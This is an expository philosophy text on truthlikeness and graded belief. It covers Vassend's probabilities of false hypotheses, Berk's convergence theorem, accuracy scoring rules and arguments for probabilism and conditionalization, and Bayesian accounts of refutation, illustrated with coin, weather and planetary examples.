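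Niiniluoto (2022), in *Vassend on Verisimilitude and Counterfactual Probabilities*, judges the idea "basically correct" but thinks its technical details need elaboration and correction, and recommends the tools in his own 1987 book. The translation needs at least one restriction, because it loses information when hypotheses overlap. Suppose tomorrow will be hot, rainy and windy, and the hypotheses are "hot" and "hot and rainy". Both are true in the actual world, so a ranking by worlds makes them equally close to the truth, but on Tichý and Oddie's average measure "hot and rainy" is closer. The translation does work for hypotheses that exclude one another, such as exact biases.

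The equivalence also depends on how we make the false supposition. It holds for Lewis's method, which he called imaging, in which we move our credence in each bias the coin might really have to the nearest candidate. For the ten tosses, this gives 0.07, 0.53 and 0.40, exactly the credences in nearness. The equivalence doesn't hold if we do what statisticians normally do, which is to apply Bayes's theorem within the supposition that one of the three models is true. That gives 0.04, 0.56 and 0.40.

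### Updating when every model is false

Ordinary updating can still lead us to the candidate closest to the truth, even if it makes us more confident than we should be. In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk proved that, under certain conditions, updating over a set of false models eventually concentrates credence on those with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution (the measure based on the ratios between true and predicted probabilities).

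For a finite list of models and independent trials with fixed chances, the proof is short. Each observation multiplies the odds between models *a* and *b* by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it, so the logarithm of the odds is a sum with one term per observation. By the law of large numbers, the average term approaches its expected value. If *t* is the true distribution and both models start with positive credence, then

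$$\frac{1}{n}\log\frac{P(a \mid e_n)}{P(b \mid e_n)} \;\to\; D(t \,\|\, b) - D(t \,\|\, a).$$

If *a* is nearer to the truth, the right-hand side is positive, and the odds in favour of *a* grow exponentially. For a coin with a true bias of 0.6, the divergence is 0.020 for the 0.5 model, 0.054 for 0.75 and 0.274 for 0.25, so credence concentrates on the 0.5 model. The inquirer thus becomes almost certain of a falsehood on the standard reading, but on Vassend's reading becomes almost certain, and rightly, that the 0.5 model is the closest of the three to the truth.

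Later mathematicians extended Berk's result to larger sets of models and to some kinds of dependent data. One remaining limit is that two models may be equally near the truth. Suppose the coin is fair and the only two models put the probability of heads at 0.25 and 0.75. Each head multiplies the odds on 0.75 by 3, and each tail divides them by 3. If the odds start even, then after 55 heads in 100 tosses, which is not unusual for a fair coin, they are 59,049 to 1. A later run of tails can reverse them, and with probability 1 the inquirer will swing forever between near-certainty in one model and near-certainty in the other.

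Credence may never concentrate on the nearest model if the list of models is infinite, and may take a very long time to do so if the list is long. In 2017, Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen simulated data whose random scatter varied from place to place, and analysed them with standard regression models, which assume that the scatter is the same everywhere. As the sample grew, credence moved to worse and worse models with more and more parameters.

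Even when the conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only that credence will concentrate on the candidate closest to the truth, which may still be far from it. If a coin's true bias is 0.9 and the candidates are 0.1 and 0.2, credence will concentrate on 0.2. That candidate is also closest in Kullback–Leibler divergence, not necessarily in numerical value. In the earlier example of a machine part with a 0.1 chance of failing, updating would make us almost certain of 0.25 rather than 0.01, although 0.01 is numerically closer.

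### Matching the evidence to the distance

Vassend (2018), in *A Verisimilitude Framework for Inductive Inference, With an Application to Phylogenetics*, argues that this last limit calls for a change in how we measure evidence. In another storm example, suppose we want to build something that can withstand strong winds, and we model the relationship between pressure and wind speed as a straight line, although we know it is curved. We care about the line's largest error. But if we make the usual assumption that the scatter follows a bell curve, the likelihood is eventually highest for the line with the smallest average squared error, which is generally a different line from the one with the smallest maximum error.

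Suppose, for example, that the true relationship is $y = x^2$ for values of *x* between 0 and 1, and that we sample these values evenly. The line $y = x - 1/6$ has the smallest average squared error of any straight line, and its largest error is 1/6. The line $y = x - 1/8$ has a largest error of only 1/8. The likelihood will favor the first line however many measurements we make, even though the second is better for the builder.

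Vassend therefore proposes replacing the likelihood, where necessary, with a measure of evidence that suits the chosen measure of closeness. The new measure has to meet two requirements. As evidence accumulates, it must favour the hypotheses that are in fact closest to the truth. It must also give the same result whether we consider two pieces of evidence together or one after the other:

$$Ev(E_1, E_2 \mid H) = Ev(E_1 \mid H, E_2) \times Ev(E_2 \mid H).$$

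We can then multiply the new measure by an initial probability and rescale, as in ordinary Bayesian updating. The 2019 paper *Justifying the Norms of Inductive Inference* continues this work and argues for two general updating rules, each reasonable in different contexts.

Vassend's main application is phylogenetics, in which biologists and linguists reconstruct the family trees of species and languages. A tree represents lineages as splitting instantly in two and never influencing each other afterwards. But species sometimes hybridise, and languages borrow from one another, so researchers generally know that every tree is false. One popular method, cladistic parsimony, is to choose the tree that requires the fewest homoplasies, which are traits that evolved separately in different lineages. If two species have eyes but their most recent common ancestor had none, eyes are a homoplasy.

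Let *n* be the number of homoplasies a tree needs to explain the data. If two sets of data require different homoplasies, their numbers add up, while the second requirement says that their evidential effects multiply. Only an exponential function turns sums into products in this way, so the measure must be

$$Ev(D \mid T) = a^{-n},$$

where *a* is a constant greater than 1. Each extra homoplasy divides a tree's support by *a*.

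This lets researchers combine parsimony with initial probabilities, which the traditional method leaves out. Joel Velasco has argued for giving equal initial probabilities to labelled histories, which are trees that also specify the order of the splits. With four species, a tree that groups them into two pairs is compatible with two orders, since either pair could have split first. A tree on which the species branch off one at a time is compatible with only one order, so it gets half the initial probability of a paired tree. If *a* is 1.5, a paired tree that needs one extra homoplasy is still favoured, by 2 to 1.5.

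The choice of *a* is a weak point. Vassend suggests a value between 1 and 2 for four species, because with anything above 2 the initial probabilities could never change the ranking. This lets the initial probabilities matter, but it isn't evidence about how much a homoplasy should count. When we don't know the right value, Vassend averages $a^{-n}$ evenly from 1 to 2, which gives $(1 - 2^{1-n})/(n-1)$. When *n* is large, this is close to $1/(n-1)$, and an extra homoplasy hardly matters. A paired tree that needs 98 homoplasies would then still score higher than an unpaired one that needs only 50. With *a* fixed at 1.5, the unpaired tree would score more than a hundred million times higher than the paired one.

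Vassend acknowledges that the reconstruction also assumes that more parsimonious trees are closer to the true history. The framework shows what someone who accepts this assumption can do with it, but gives no reason to accept it.

### The effect of the list and the distance

The probability that a hypothesis is the closest to the truth depends on which rivals we consider, whereas on the standard reading the probability that it is true does not. The table shows the effect of dropping or adding a candidate in the coin example, after six heads in ten tosses.

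| Candidates | Method | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original three | nearest | 0.07 | 0.53 | – | 0.40 |
| | ordinary updating | 0.04 | 0.56 | – | 0.40 |
| Without 0.25 | nearest | – | 0.60 | – | 0.40 |
| | ordinary updating | – | 0.58 | – | 0.42 |
| With 0.55 | nearest | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| | ordinary updating | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.24 |

Some change in this credence is harmless when a hypothesis is added, just as the chance of being the tallest person in a room depends on who else is there. But adding 0.55 also reverses the order of 0.5 and 0.75, because the credence that 0.55 is closest comes mostly at the expense of its neighbour, 0.5. If we compare only 0.5 and 0.75, the credence that 0.5 is closer to the truth is still 0.60.

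Ordinary updating with equal initial probabilities avoids the reversal, because the odds between two models depend only on how well each predicted the data. Expected distance also avoids it, because the expected squared distance from the true bias is 0.026 for a hypothesized bias of 0.5 and 0.046 for 0.75, whatever other hypotheses are on the list. So the credence that a hypothesis is the closest to the truth is useful when we must pick one from a fixed list, but it is a poor guide to how the hypotheses compare.

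The probability also depends on how we measure distance. In the coin example, replacing numerical distance with Kullback–Leibler divergence changes the credences for the original three candidates only slightly, from 0.07, 0.53 and 0.40 to 0.07, 0.55 and 0.38. The choice of measure matters more in the storm example. Suppose we know that wind speed changes only slowly with pressure. If we care about a line's largest error, we can rule out some very steep lines in advance. Vassend argues that if we care only about its smallest error, we should favour steep lines, because they have a better chance of crossing the true curve somewhere.

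The smallest-error measure causes a problem that Vassend doesn't discuss. Every line that crosses the curve has a smallest error of zero, so countless lines tie for closest. The lines are then no longer exclusive alternatives, which is the fault Vassend found with approximate truth.

Vassend concludes from such cases that if the right measure of closeness depends on our goals, and the probability of a false hypothesis depends on the measure, then our goals partly determine which probabilities are rational. In standard Bayesian decision theory, by contrast, our goals affect how much we value outcomes but not how probable we think they are.

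This conclusion is less surprising than it seems, because "this line has the smallest maximum error" and "this line comes nearest to the curve at some point" are different claims, and one person can give them different credences on the same evidence. A builder and a meteorologist may ask about different claims because they have different goals, but they needn't disagree about the probability of either. Vassend can resist this reply only by insisting that the probability belongs to the line itself and not to a claim about its nearness. That position is hard to maintain given the coin example, where after 1,000 tosses the probabilities it yields are very different from reasonable credences about which hypothesis is nearest.

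## Scoring the credences themselves

Most of the methods so far score hypotheses, and use credences to estimate how well a hypothesis would score. Epistemic utility theorists score the credences instead. They treat a credence in the ordinary way, as a degree of belief that something is true, and ask how accurate a person's credences are taken together. A person can be scored without accepting any hypothesis. For example, a forecaster with credence 0.7 in rain gets a score once it has rained or stayed dry, even if they never said "it will rain".

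Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, uses Jeffrey's distinction between guesses and estimates to explain how one credence can be closer to the truth than another. If a baseball player gets five hits in the next ten at-bats, guesses of three and nine are equally wrong, but three is the better estimate. An estimate can be a number that couldn't be exactly right, such as 3.27 hits. Joyce treats a credence as an estimate of a truth value, with 1 for true and 0 for false. If it rains, a credence of 0.7 in rain is closer to the truth than 0.6.

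Scoring a credence measures how close a number is to a truth value, which is different from measuring truthlikeness. A credence of 0.7 that there are nine planets and a credence of 0.7 that there are nine billion are equally far from 0, the truth value of both claims, although the first claim is closer to the truth.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The best-known score comes from weather forecasting. Norton (2017) reports in *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities* that the meteorologist Glenn Brier worried in 1950 that forecasters were adjusting their forecasts to suit how their employers rated them. A forecaster who must name a single temperature does best to name the most probable one if only exact hits count, the median if the rating uses the average error, and the mean if it uses squared errors. Brier asked for probabilities instead and penalised each by its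 squared distance from the truth value. The main alternative uses logarithms. The penalties for a credence *p* in one proposition are as follows:

| | If the proposition is true | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | $(1-p)^2$ | $p^2$ |
| Logarithmic score | $-\ln p$ | $-\ln(1-p)$ |

A credence of 0.7 in rain gets a Brier penalty of 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it doesn't. Its logarithmic penalties are 0.36 and 1.20. Being certain of a falsehood gets a Brier penalty of 1, the largest possible for one credence, and an infinite logarithmic penalty.

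The Brier and logarithmic scores can therefore rank people differently. Suppose two propositions are true. One person has credence 0.01 in the first and 1 in the second, while another has 0.29 in each. The first person has a slightly lower total Brier penalty, 0.98 compared with 1.01, but a much higher total logarithmic penalty, 4.61 compared with 2.48.

To score a set of credences, we also have to decide which ones to count. Take the forecaster who gave credence 0.5 to hot and rainy weather, 0.2 to hot and dry, 0.2 to cold and rainy, and 0.1 to cold and dry. Suppose the weather turns out hot and rainy. We could score only the credence in rain, which is 0.7, for a Brier penalty of 0.09. We could score the four complete answers, for a total of 0.25 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.34. Or we could score all sixteen propositions that the four possibilities allow, including "hot", "hot or dry" and the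 tautology, for a total of 1.36.

The last total is four times the one before. With the Brier score, this holds for any probabilistic credences over four possibilities, so scoring every proposition equally ranks such credences in the same order as scoring only the complete answers. With the logarithmic score, the ranking can depend on which propositions are scored. Statisticians usually apply it only to the credence in the true complete answer, which is 0.5 here and gives a penalty of 0.69. A second forecaster who put the other 0.5 entirely on cold and dry weather would get the same penalty. If we apply the logarithmic score to all sixteen propositions, the first forecaster has the lower total penalty, 4.94 against 5.55.

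### Why the score should be proper

A score is proper if people whose credences obey the probability axioms always expect them to do at least as well as any others. It is strictly proper if they expect any others to do worse. Suppose the forecaster, with credence 0.7 in rain, considers reporting some other number *x*. The expected Brier penalty is

$$0.7(1-x)^2 + 0.3x^2 = 0.21 + (x-0.7)^2,$$

which is smallest when *x* is 0.7. The table compares this with the logarithmic score and with absolute error, the plain distance between the report and the truth value.

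| Report | Expected Brier penalty | Expected logarithmic penalty | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

With absolute error, the forecaster expects to do best by being certain of rain, despite having learned nothing new. Cevolani and Festa's similarity measure has the same effect, since it subtracts absolute errors from 1. Of the powers of the error, only the square makes the forecaster's actual credence, 0.7, the best report. If we cube the errors, the best report is about 0.60, and if we raise them to the power 1.5, it is about 0.84.

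An employer would want a proper score because it encourages honest forecasts. Epistemic utility theorists need another reason, because they evaluate the credences people hold, not the ones they report. Joyce, in *Accuracy and Coherence* (2009), argues that any probabilistic credences could be the right ones to have. For example, someone might know that the chance of rain is 0.7 and know nothing else relevant. If the correct score led this person to expect certainty to be more accurate than a credence of 0.7, a reasonable credence would undermine itself. Joyce compares this to believing "it is raining, but I don't believe it is".

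Some philosophers have nevertheless defended absolute error. Patrick Maher finds it natural and points out that teachers use something like it when they average marks. Joyce replies with the example of a fair die. Someone with credence 1/6 in each face has an average absolute error of 10/36, or about 0.28, whichever face comes up. Someone with credence 0 in every face has an average of only 1/6, or about 0.17. So, by absolute error, it is more accurate to be certain that the die will land on no face. Under the Brier score, the sensible credences have the lower penalty, about 0.14 compared with 0.17. This seems a decisive objection to absolute error as a general measure, though it doesn't show that every acceptable score must be strictly proper.

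### The argument for probabilistic credences

The main use of these scores has been to argue for probabilism, the view that rational credences obey the probability axioms. An older argument says that people who break the axioms will accept bets that together guarantee a loss. Joyce objects that losing money is a practical failing, and looks for something wrong with the credences as a picture of the world. The current version of the argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) sets it out, has these steps:

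1. Accuracy is what makes credences good, and every legitimate measure of it is continuous and strictly proper.
2. It is irrational to hold credences if some alternative is more accurate however the world turns out, provided that nothing beats the alternative in the same way.
3. For any credences that break the probability axioms, there is such an alternative, and it obeys the axioms. For credences that obey them, there is none.
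4. So rational credences obey the axioms.

Suppose someone has credence 0.6 that it will rain and 0.2 that it won't, which adds up to 0.8. The total Brier penalty is 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20 if it rains and 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.00 if it doesn't. Credences of 0.7 and 0.3 would give penalties of 0.18 and 0.98, which are 0.02 lower in each case.

We can see why by plotting the credence in rain against the credence in no rain. The two possible truths are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the probabilistic credences lie on the line between them. The Brier penalty is the squared distance to the true point. By Pythagoras's theorem, moving from a point off the line to the nearest point on it brings us closer to both ends. The other half of step 3 follows from propriety. If some alternative had a smaller penalty than a set of probabilistic credences in every case, it would also have a smaller expected penalty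 by those credences, which is impossible under a strictly proper score.

Joyce's 1998 proof relied on six conditions instead of propriety. Joyce later conceded that some of them were not well justified and that they were stronger than necessary. Many versions of the theorem also assumed that the total penalty is the sum of the penalties for single credences. Pettigrew dropped this assumption in *Accuracy-First Epistemology Without Additivity*. Pruss reports in *The Dialectics of Accuracy Arguments for Probabilism* that Pettigrew's proof was flawed but that others have since found correct ones.

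Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson object that accuracy can conflict with evidence. Suppose we know that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and someone has credence 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. Every pair of credences that is more accurate than this one however the coin lands includes a credence in heads other than 0.7, so following the argument seems to mean abandoning the one credence that fits the evidence. But the argument's conclusion is only that the original pair is irrational, which doesn't require a move to one of the pairs that beat it. Credences of 0.7 and 0.3 are less accurate than the original pair if the coin lands tails, but their expected penalty, given the known chances, is 0.42, compared with 0.51 for the original pair.

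### The argument for conditionalization

Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, use expected accuracy to defend the standard rule for learning, proving that, under certain conditions, no other updating rule has as high an expected epistemic utility. Suppose the forecaster is about to check whether a barometer is falling or rising, and has credence 0.6 in a falling barometer and rain, 0.15 in a falling barometer and dry weather, 0.1 in a rising barometer and rain, and 0.15 in a rising barometer and dry weather. The overall credence in rain is again 0.7. The forecaster can compare several plans for responding to the barometer.

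| Plan | Credence in rain if falling | Credence in rain if rising | Expected Brier penalty | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditionalize | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Ignore the barometer | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Jump to certainty | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

We can show that conditionalization has the smallest expected Brier penalty by considering each barometer reading separately. The forecaster thinks rain is four times as likely as dry weather in the cases where the barometer is falling. Under a strictly proper score such as Brier's, 0.8 is therefore the best credence in rain to plan for those cases. The same reasoning gives 0.4 for a rising barometer, and a plan that is best for each reading is best overall. Under absolute error, the best plan would instead be to become certain of rain if the barometer is falling and certain of dry weather if it is rising.

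This shows which plan to make before looking at the barometer, but not why the forecaster should stick to it afterwards. Hannes Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew proposed an argument that applies after the evidence is in. The forecaster keeps using the old credences as weights, but counts only the possibilities that the evidence leaves open. If the barometer is falling, the forecaster minimises $0.6(1-x)^2 + 0.15x^2$, and the answer is again 0.8. Pettigrew gave up this argument for a time but accepts it again in *Reviving an old argument for Conditionalization* (2023). The argument's weak point is its choice of weights, which add up to 0.75 and so are no longer the forecaster's credences. Someone who doubts conditionalization may ask why they should still count.

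*An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II* (Leitgeb and Pettigrew 2010) also covers evidence that makes a proposition more probable without making it certain. Leitgeb and Pettigrew show that Jeffrey's rule for such cases conflicts with their accuracy norm unless we add a further assumption, and they recommend a different rule.

### Does the choice of score do all the work?

Norton thinks the case for probabilism is circular. He argues that very little follows from the idea alone that credences should be close to the truth, and that the result depends on choosing a score that already favours probabilities. Changing the exponent in the Brier score from 2 to 2.01 or 1.99 is enough to invalidate the proof.

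Suppose a question has three complete answers, and someone has credence 1/3 in each. If we raise the errors to the power 2.01, credences of about 0.335 in each answer are more accurate than credences of 1/3 whichever answer is true, although they add up to slightly more than 1. If we cube the errors, the best equal credences are about 0.414 each. An argument of the same form would then imply that we should give up probabilistic credences.

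Defenders can reply that these scores are flawed. If three people have equal chances of winning a draw, a credence of 1/3 in each is clearly reasonable, and a score that makes it irrational can't be right. Joyce's 2009 theorem needs little more than this. It assumes that the score is finite and continuous, that moving credences closer to the truth values always improves it, and that no alternative to a probabilistic set of credences scores better in every case. It follows that, for any credences that break the probability axioms, some probabilistic alternative scores better in every case. The theorem therefore assumes that probabilistic credences are permissible and concludes that no others are.

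Pruss, developing Norton's point, describes an opponent whom this wouldn't persuade. They think some non-probabilistic credences are reasonable too, and have a way of making decisions with them that avoids guaranteed losses. If reasonable credences shouldn't recommend their own replacement, the opponent will want a score by which none of the credences they consider reasonable do so. But no such score can also support the argument for probabilism, because if some alternative scores better than a set of credences in every case, any sensible way of comparing options will rank the alternative higher.

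Another reply is to derive the score from premises that don't mention propriety. Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2010), in *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism I*, argue that someone trying to minimise inaccuracy can avoid certain dilemmas only by using a quadratic measure, such as the Brier score. In *How should we measure accuracy in epistemology?*, Pettigrew starts instead from calibration, the match between credences and frequencies. Credences are perfectly calibrated if 70 per cent of the propositions with credence 0.7 are true, and likewise for every other value.

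Calibration alone is a poor measure of accuracy. If two of four propositions are true, a credence of 0.5 in all four is perfectly calibrated. Credences of 1 in both truths and 0.1 and 0 in the falsehoods are much closer to the truth but not perfectly calibrated. The first set lacks refinement, which means sorting truths from falsehoods. Pettigrew requires that closeness to the truth values always equal calibration plus refinement when we use the same measure of distance for all three. He proves that every measure meeting this requirement gives a strictly proper score.

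Norton would expect this requirement to hide the conclusion too, because the premises of a valid argument must be at least as strong as its conclusion. But that is true of every valid argument, including good ones, so the value of this one depends on whether someone who doubts probabilism has reason to accept its premises. Someone with no view about non-probabilistic credences may well accept Joyce's premise that probabilistic ones are always permissible, and so learn something from the theorem. Pruss's opponent, however, has a principled reason to reject the package of premises. Norton is therefore right that accuracy alone doesn't establish probabilism, but the charge of circularity is too strong.

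### Extensionality, Kepler and Copernicus

Under Extensionality, one of Joyce's original conditions, the inaccuracy of a set of credences depends only on how strong they are and which propositions are true. It doesn't depend on how informative a proposition is, how well the evidence supports it or, if it is false, how close it is to the truth. Joyce doesn't deny that some of these things are valuable, but he thinks they belong to a broader measure of how good a person's beliefs are, of which accuracy is only one part. In 2009 he discussed whether a high credence in a falsehood might be less bad if the falsehood is close to the truth, and left readers to decide whether a measure of epistemic value should allow for this.

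The 1998 paper considers an objection about truthlikeness. Suppose Copernicus believed that the earth's orbit was circular just as firmly as Kepler believed that it was elliptical. Both were wrong, because the moon and the other planets pull the earth slightly off an ellipse. Extensionality gives the two beliefs the same penalty, even though Kepler was obviously nearer the truth.

Joyce agrees that Kepler's beliefs were more accurate, but attributes this to the other beliefs that came with his belief in an elliptical orbit. Someone who is confident that the orbit is elliptical will also be confident of many truths that a believer in circular orbits will reject, such as that the earth's average distance from the sun differs from season to season. Kepler's credences as a whole therefore score better, even though his credence in the ellipse does not. Joyce suspects that most intuitions about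 falsehoods being close to the truth can be explained this way.

The weather cube shows how the reply is supposed to work. Suppose tomorrow will be hot, rainy and windy. One person is certain that it will be hot, rainy and still, and another that it will be cold, dry and still. Each gets a Brier penalty of 1 for that belief. But if we score their credences in "hot", "rainy" and "windy" separately, the first person's penalties total 1 and the second's total 3.

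As in the Tichý–Miller proof, though, the second person is also right about some things that the first gets wrong, such as "cold or windy". Joyce's reply therefore depends on which of a person's other beliefs we score and how much each counts. That choice is central to Oddie's later theorem and to the weighted scores others offered in response.

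## What refutation does to graded belief

In the simplest kind of refutation, a hypothesis implies that something won't happen, and then it happens. One black swan refutes "all swans are white". Popper built his account of science on this piece of logic. Advocates of graded belief treat it as the extreme case of something evidence does all the time, which is to shift credence from one hypothesis to another. By Bayes's theorem, evidence E changes the odds between two rival hypotheses as follows:

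$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)} \times \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}$$

The middle term is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the two hypotheses made the evidence E. If $H_1$ gave E a probability of zero, the new credence in $H_1$ is zero, however high the old one was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* calls this an extended notion of falsification, since a hypothesis can give E a probability of zero without logically contradicting it.

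A medical test shows how ordinary evidence approaches this limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* defines a test's sensitivity as the proportion of people with the disease who test positive. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of being ill, and healthy people never test positive. The table shows how a negative result changes the credence that the patient is ill.

| Sensitivity | Chance of a negative result if ill | Likelihood ratio against illness | Credence in illness afterwards |
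|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1 | 10 | 0.091 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 100 | 0.0099 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.0010 |
| 100% | 0 | infinite | 0 |

Only the last row shows strict falsification, but for most purposes the row above it is just as good. Even someone who starts out thinking a hypothesis a million times as plausible as its rival will give it a credence below 0.001 after evidence that favours the rival by a billion to one. Three independent tests that each favour the rival by 1,000 to one provide that much evidence.

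Part of Popper's contrast between refuting and confirming a hypothesis still holds in this framework. A single observation incompatible with a hypothesis takes its credence to 0, but taking it to 1 requires evidence that eliminates every rival, including those nobody has thought of. A doctor who has ruled out every disease on a list but one may still be wrong about the diagnosis, because the list may be incomplete. But if a disease has a credence near 0 compared with the others on the list, adding unlisted diseases can only lower it further.

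Costa (2025), in *Evidence and Elimination*, concludes that refutation is always comparative, and that we reject a theory because it makes the data vastly less probable than some rival does. This describes the first three rows of the table well. A likelihood of zero doesn't depend on any particular rival, but the credence the refuted hypothesis loses must still go to other hypotheses. If every hypothesis under consideration forbids what we observe, conditionalization requires dividing by zero. We then need a new hypothesis, which conditionalization doesn't supply.

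### Why strict refutation is rare

Conditionalization never raises a credence of zero. This is reasonable if the evidence is certain, but people make mistakes about evidence. Suppose a forecaster hears on the radio that tomorrow will be windy, conditionalizes on "it will be windy", and then learns that the station was replaying last week's programme. The possibilities without wind still have zero credence, and no later evidence can raise it. The forecaster would have been safer conditionalizing on "the radio said it will be windy", which allows for the radio being wrong.

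Sometimes we can't state exactly what we have learned, as when we half-hear a forecast through static. Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases. If experience changes our credence in E to *q*, and doesn't otherwise affect what we think E would show, then

$$P_{\text{new}}(H) = q\,P_{\text{old}}(H \mid E) + (1-q)\,P_{\text{old}}(H \mid \text{not-}E).$$

When *q* is 1, this is ordinary conditionalization. Suppose the forecaster starts with a credence of 1/8 in each corner of the weather cube, and the half-heard forecast raises the credence in wind to 0.95. "Hot, rainy and still" had a credence of 1/4 given no wind and 0 given wind, so its credence is now 0.05 × 1/4 = 0.0125. If the forecaster later discovers the mistake and returns to a credence of 1/2 in wind, the credence in "hot, rainy and still" returns to 1/8.

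Even evidence that is certain rarely contradicts a theory taken alone. Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine pointed out that we derive predictions from a theory together with auxiliary assumptions, so a failed prediction shows only that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false. In the early nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus strayed from the path they had calculated from Newton's theory. The calculation assumed that no unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. Suppose an astronomer had a credence of 0.9 in the theory and, independently, 0.6 in that assumption. Suppose also that the observed path was impossible if both were true, and equally probable in each of the other three cases.

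| Newton's theory | Unknown planet | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | no | 0.54 | 0 |
| true | yes | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| false | no | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| false | yes | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The credence in Newton's theory falls only from 0.9 to 0.78, while the credence that there is no unknown planet falls from 0.6 to 0.13. Astronomers looked for a planet and found Neptune in 1846.

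Astronomers also proposed an unseen planet when Mercury's orbit failed to match the theory, but repeated searches found no planet close enough to the sun to explain it. If the credence that there is no such planet is 0.99 instead of 0.6, the same calculation lowers the credence in Newton's theory from 0.9 to 0.08. Einstein's general theory of relativity later predicted Mercury's orbit correctly.

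Costa uses both episodes to argue that Bayesian comparison resolves Duhem and Quine's difficulty, because it treats a theory and its auxiliary assumptions as a single model and compares it with other such models. It also penalizes rescuing a theory by adding adjustable assumptions, since a model's likelihood is an average over all the values its adjustable parts could take. If a modified theory could have accommodated any of a hundred equally credible sizes of anomaly, it gives the actual size a probability of only 1/100. A rival that predicted exactly that size becomes 100 times more probable relative to it. But the anomaly counts against whichever part of the model we trusted less to begin with, so two astronomers who disagreed about unknown planets could reasonably draw different conclusions about Newton's theory from the same anomaly.

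Hypotheses about chances are hard to strictly refute for another reason. A fair coin can land heads a thousand times in a row, so no finite run of tosses is impossible on the hypothesis that it is fair. A hypothesis about chances can have zero likelihood only if it gives some outcome zero chance, as the stock-market forecast did when it confined the index to values between 98 and 102.

Whether we can refute a hypothesis also depends on which experiments we can do. Suppose a bag holds three marbles, either two black and one white or two white and one black. If we may only draw one at a time and put it back, each white draw doubles the odds against "two black". Ten white draws in a row multiply those odds by 1,024, but the hypothesis remains possible. If we may empty the bag, we can refute the hypothesis outright if it is false.

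### Popper's aim and degrees of falsifiability

Popper could reply that it hardly matters whether a refuted theory has a credence of 0 or 0.001, because high probability was never the aim. Scientists want informative theories, which are improbable from the start, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the Popperian picture as progress through highly improbable conjectures and their refutation. A Bayesian can accept this much, since assigning credences to theories doesn't commit anyone to preferring those with high credences.

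Improbability is not a virtue in itself. In a place where the weather is nearly always hot, rainy and windy, "cold, dry and still" is much less probable than "hot, rainy and windy" but no more informative. Someone who forecasts cold, dry and still weather without special evidence isn't being bold in any useful sense. So Popper's preference for risky theories needs a measure of risk other than low credence.

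One approach replaces Popper's yes-or-no notion of falsifiability with degrees. A theory is more falsifiable the more it rules out and the more severely the available experiments can test it. Peter Milne proposed measuring a test's severity by its expected disconfirmation. Suppose we measure disconfirmation by the logarithm of the ratio of the old credence to the new one, and start with even odds on the two hypotheses about the marbles. Drawing one marble is equally likely to raise the credence in "two black" to 2/3 or lower it to 1/3, so the expected disconfirmation is about 0.06. Emptying the bag has an even chance of lowering that credence to zero, so the expected disconfirmation is infinite. Wayne Myrvold suggested defining a hypothesis's boldness as the severity of the hardest test we could give it.

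This supports testing highly falsifiable theories first, because we will discover their mistakes sooner, but it doesn't give us a reason to think they are closer to the truth. "Cold, dry and still" is just as easy to refute as "hot, rainy and still", whatever the weather turns out to be.

### When the refuted hypothesis is the closest

Suppose a forecaster is sure that tomorrow's weather will have at least two of the three traits hot, rainy and windy. That leaves "hot, rainy and windy" and its three neighbours on the cube, each of which lacks one trait. The forecaster gives each of these four possibilities a credence of 1/4, then learns that one trait will be absent, but not which. This refutes "hot, rainy and windy" and raises the credence in each neighbour to 1/3.

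| Hypothesis | Credence before | Expected distance before | Credence after | Expected distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot, rainy, windy | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 1 |
| hot, rainy, still | 1/4 | 5/4 | 1/3 | 4/3 |
| hot, dry, windy | 1/4 | 5/4 | 1/3 | 4/3 |
| cold, rainy, windy | 1/4 | 5/4 | 1/3 | 4/3 |

The refuted hypothesis is now certain to be wrong about exactly one trait, so its expected distance from the truth is 1. Each surviving hypothesis has a 1/3 chance of being exactly right and a 2/3 chance of being wrong about two traits, because any two survivors differ on two traits. Its expected distance is 2/3 × 2 = 4/3. None of the eight corners of the cube has a lower expected distance than the refuted hypothesis.

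This result depends on how much worse two errors are than one. A survivor's expected distance is two thirds of the distance assigned to two errors, so the refuted hypothesis scores better only if two errors are more than one and a half times as bad as one. City-block distance makes them twice as bad. If we took square roots of the distances, two errors would count as about 1.41 and each survivor would score 0.94, slightly better than the refuted hypothesis's score of 1.

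The result also depends on which incomplete answers we compare. The forecaster knows that the weather will have exactly two of the traits. On Tichý and Oddie's average measure, this known truth is at distance 4/3, further from the actual weather than the refuted hypothesis. On Niiniluoto's min-sum measure, with the weights used before, the known truth scores 0.11 and the refuted hypothesis 0.25, so the known truth is closer. But each survivor has an expected score of 0.33, so the refuted hypothesis still has a better expected score than every other complete answer.

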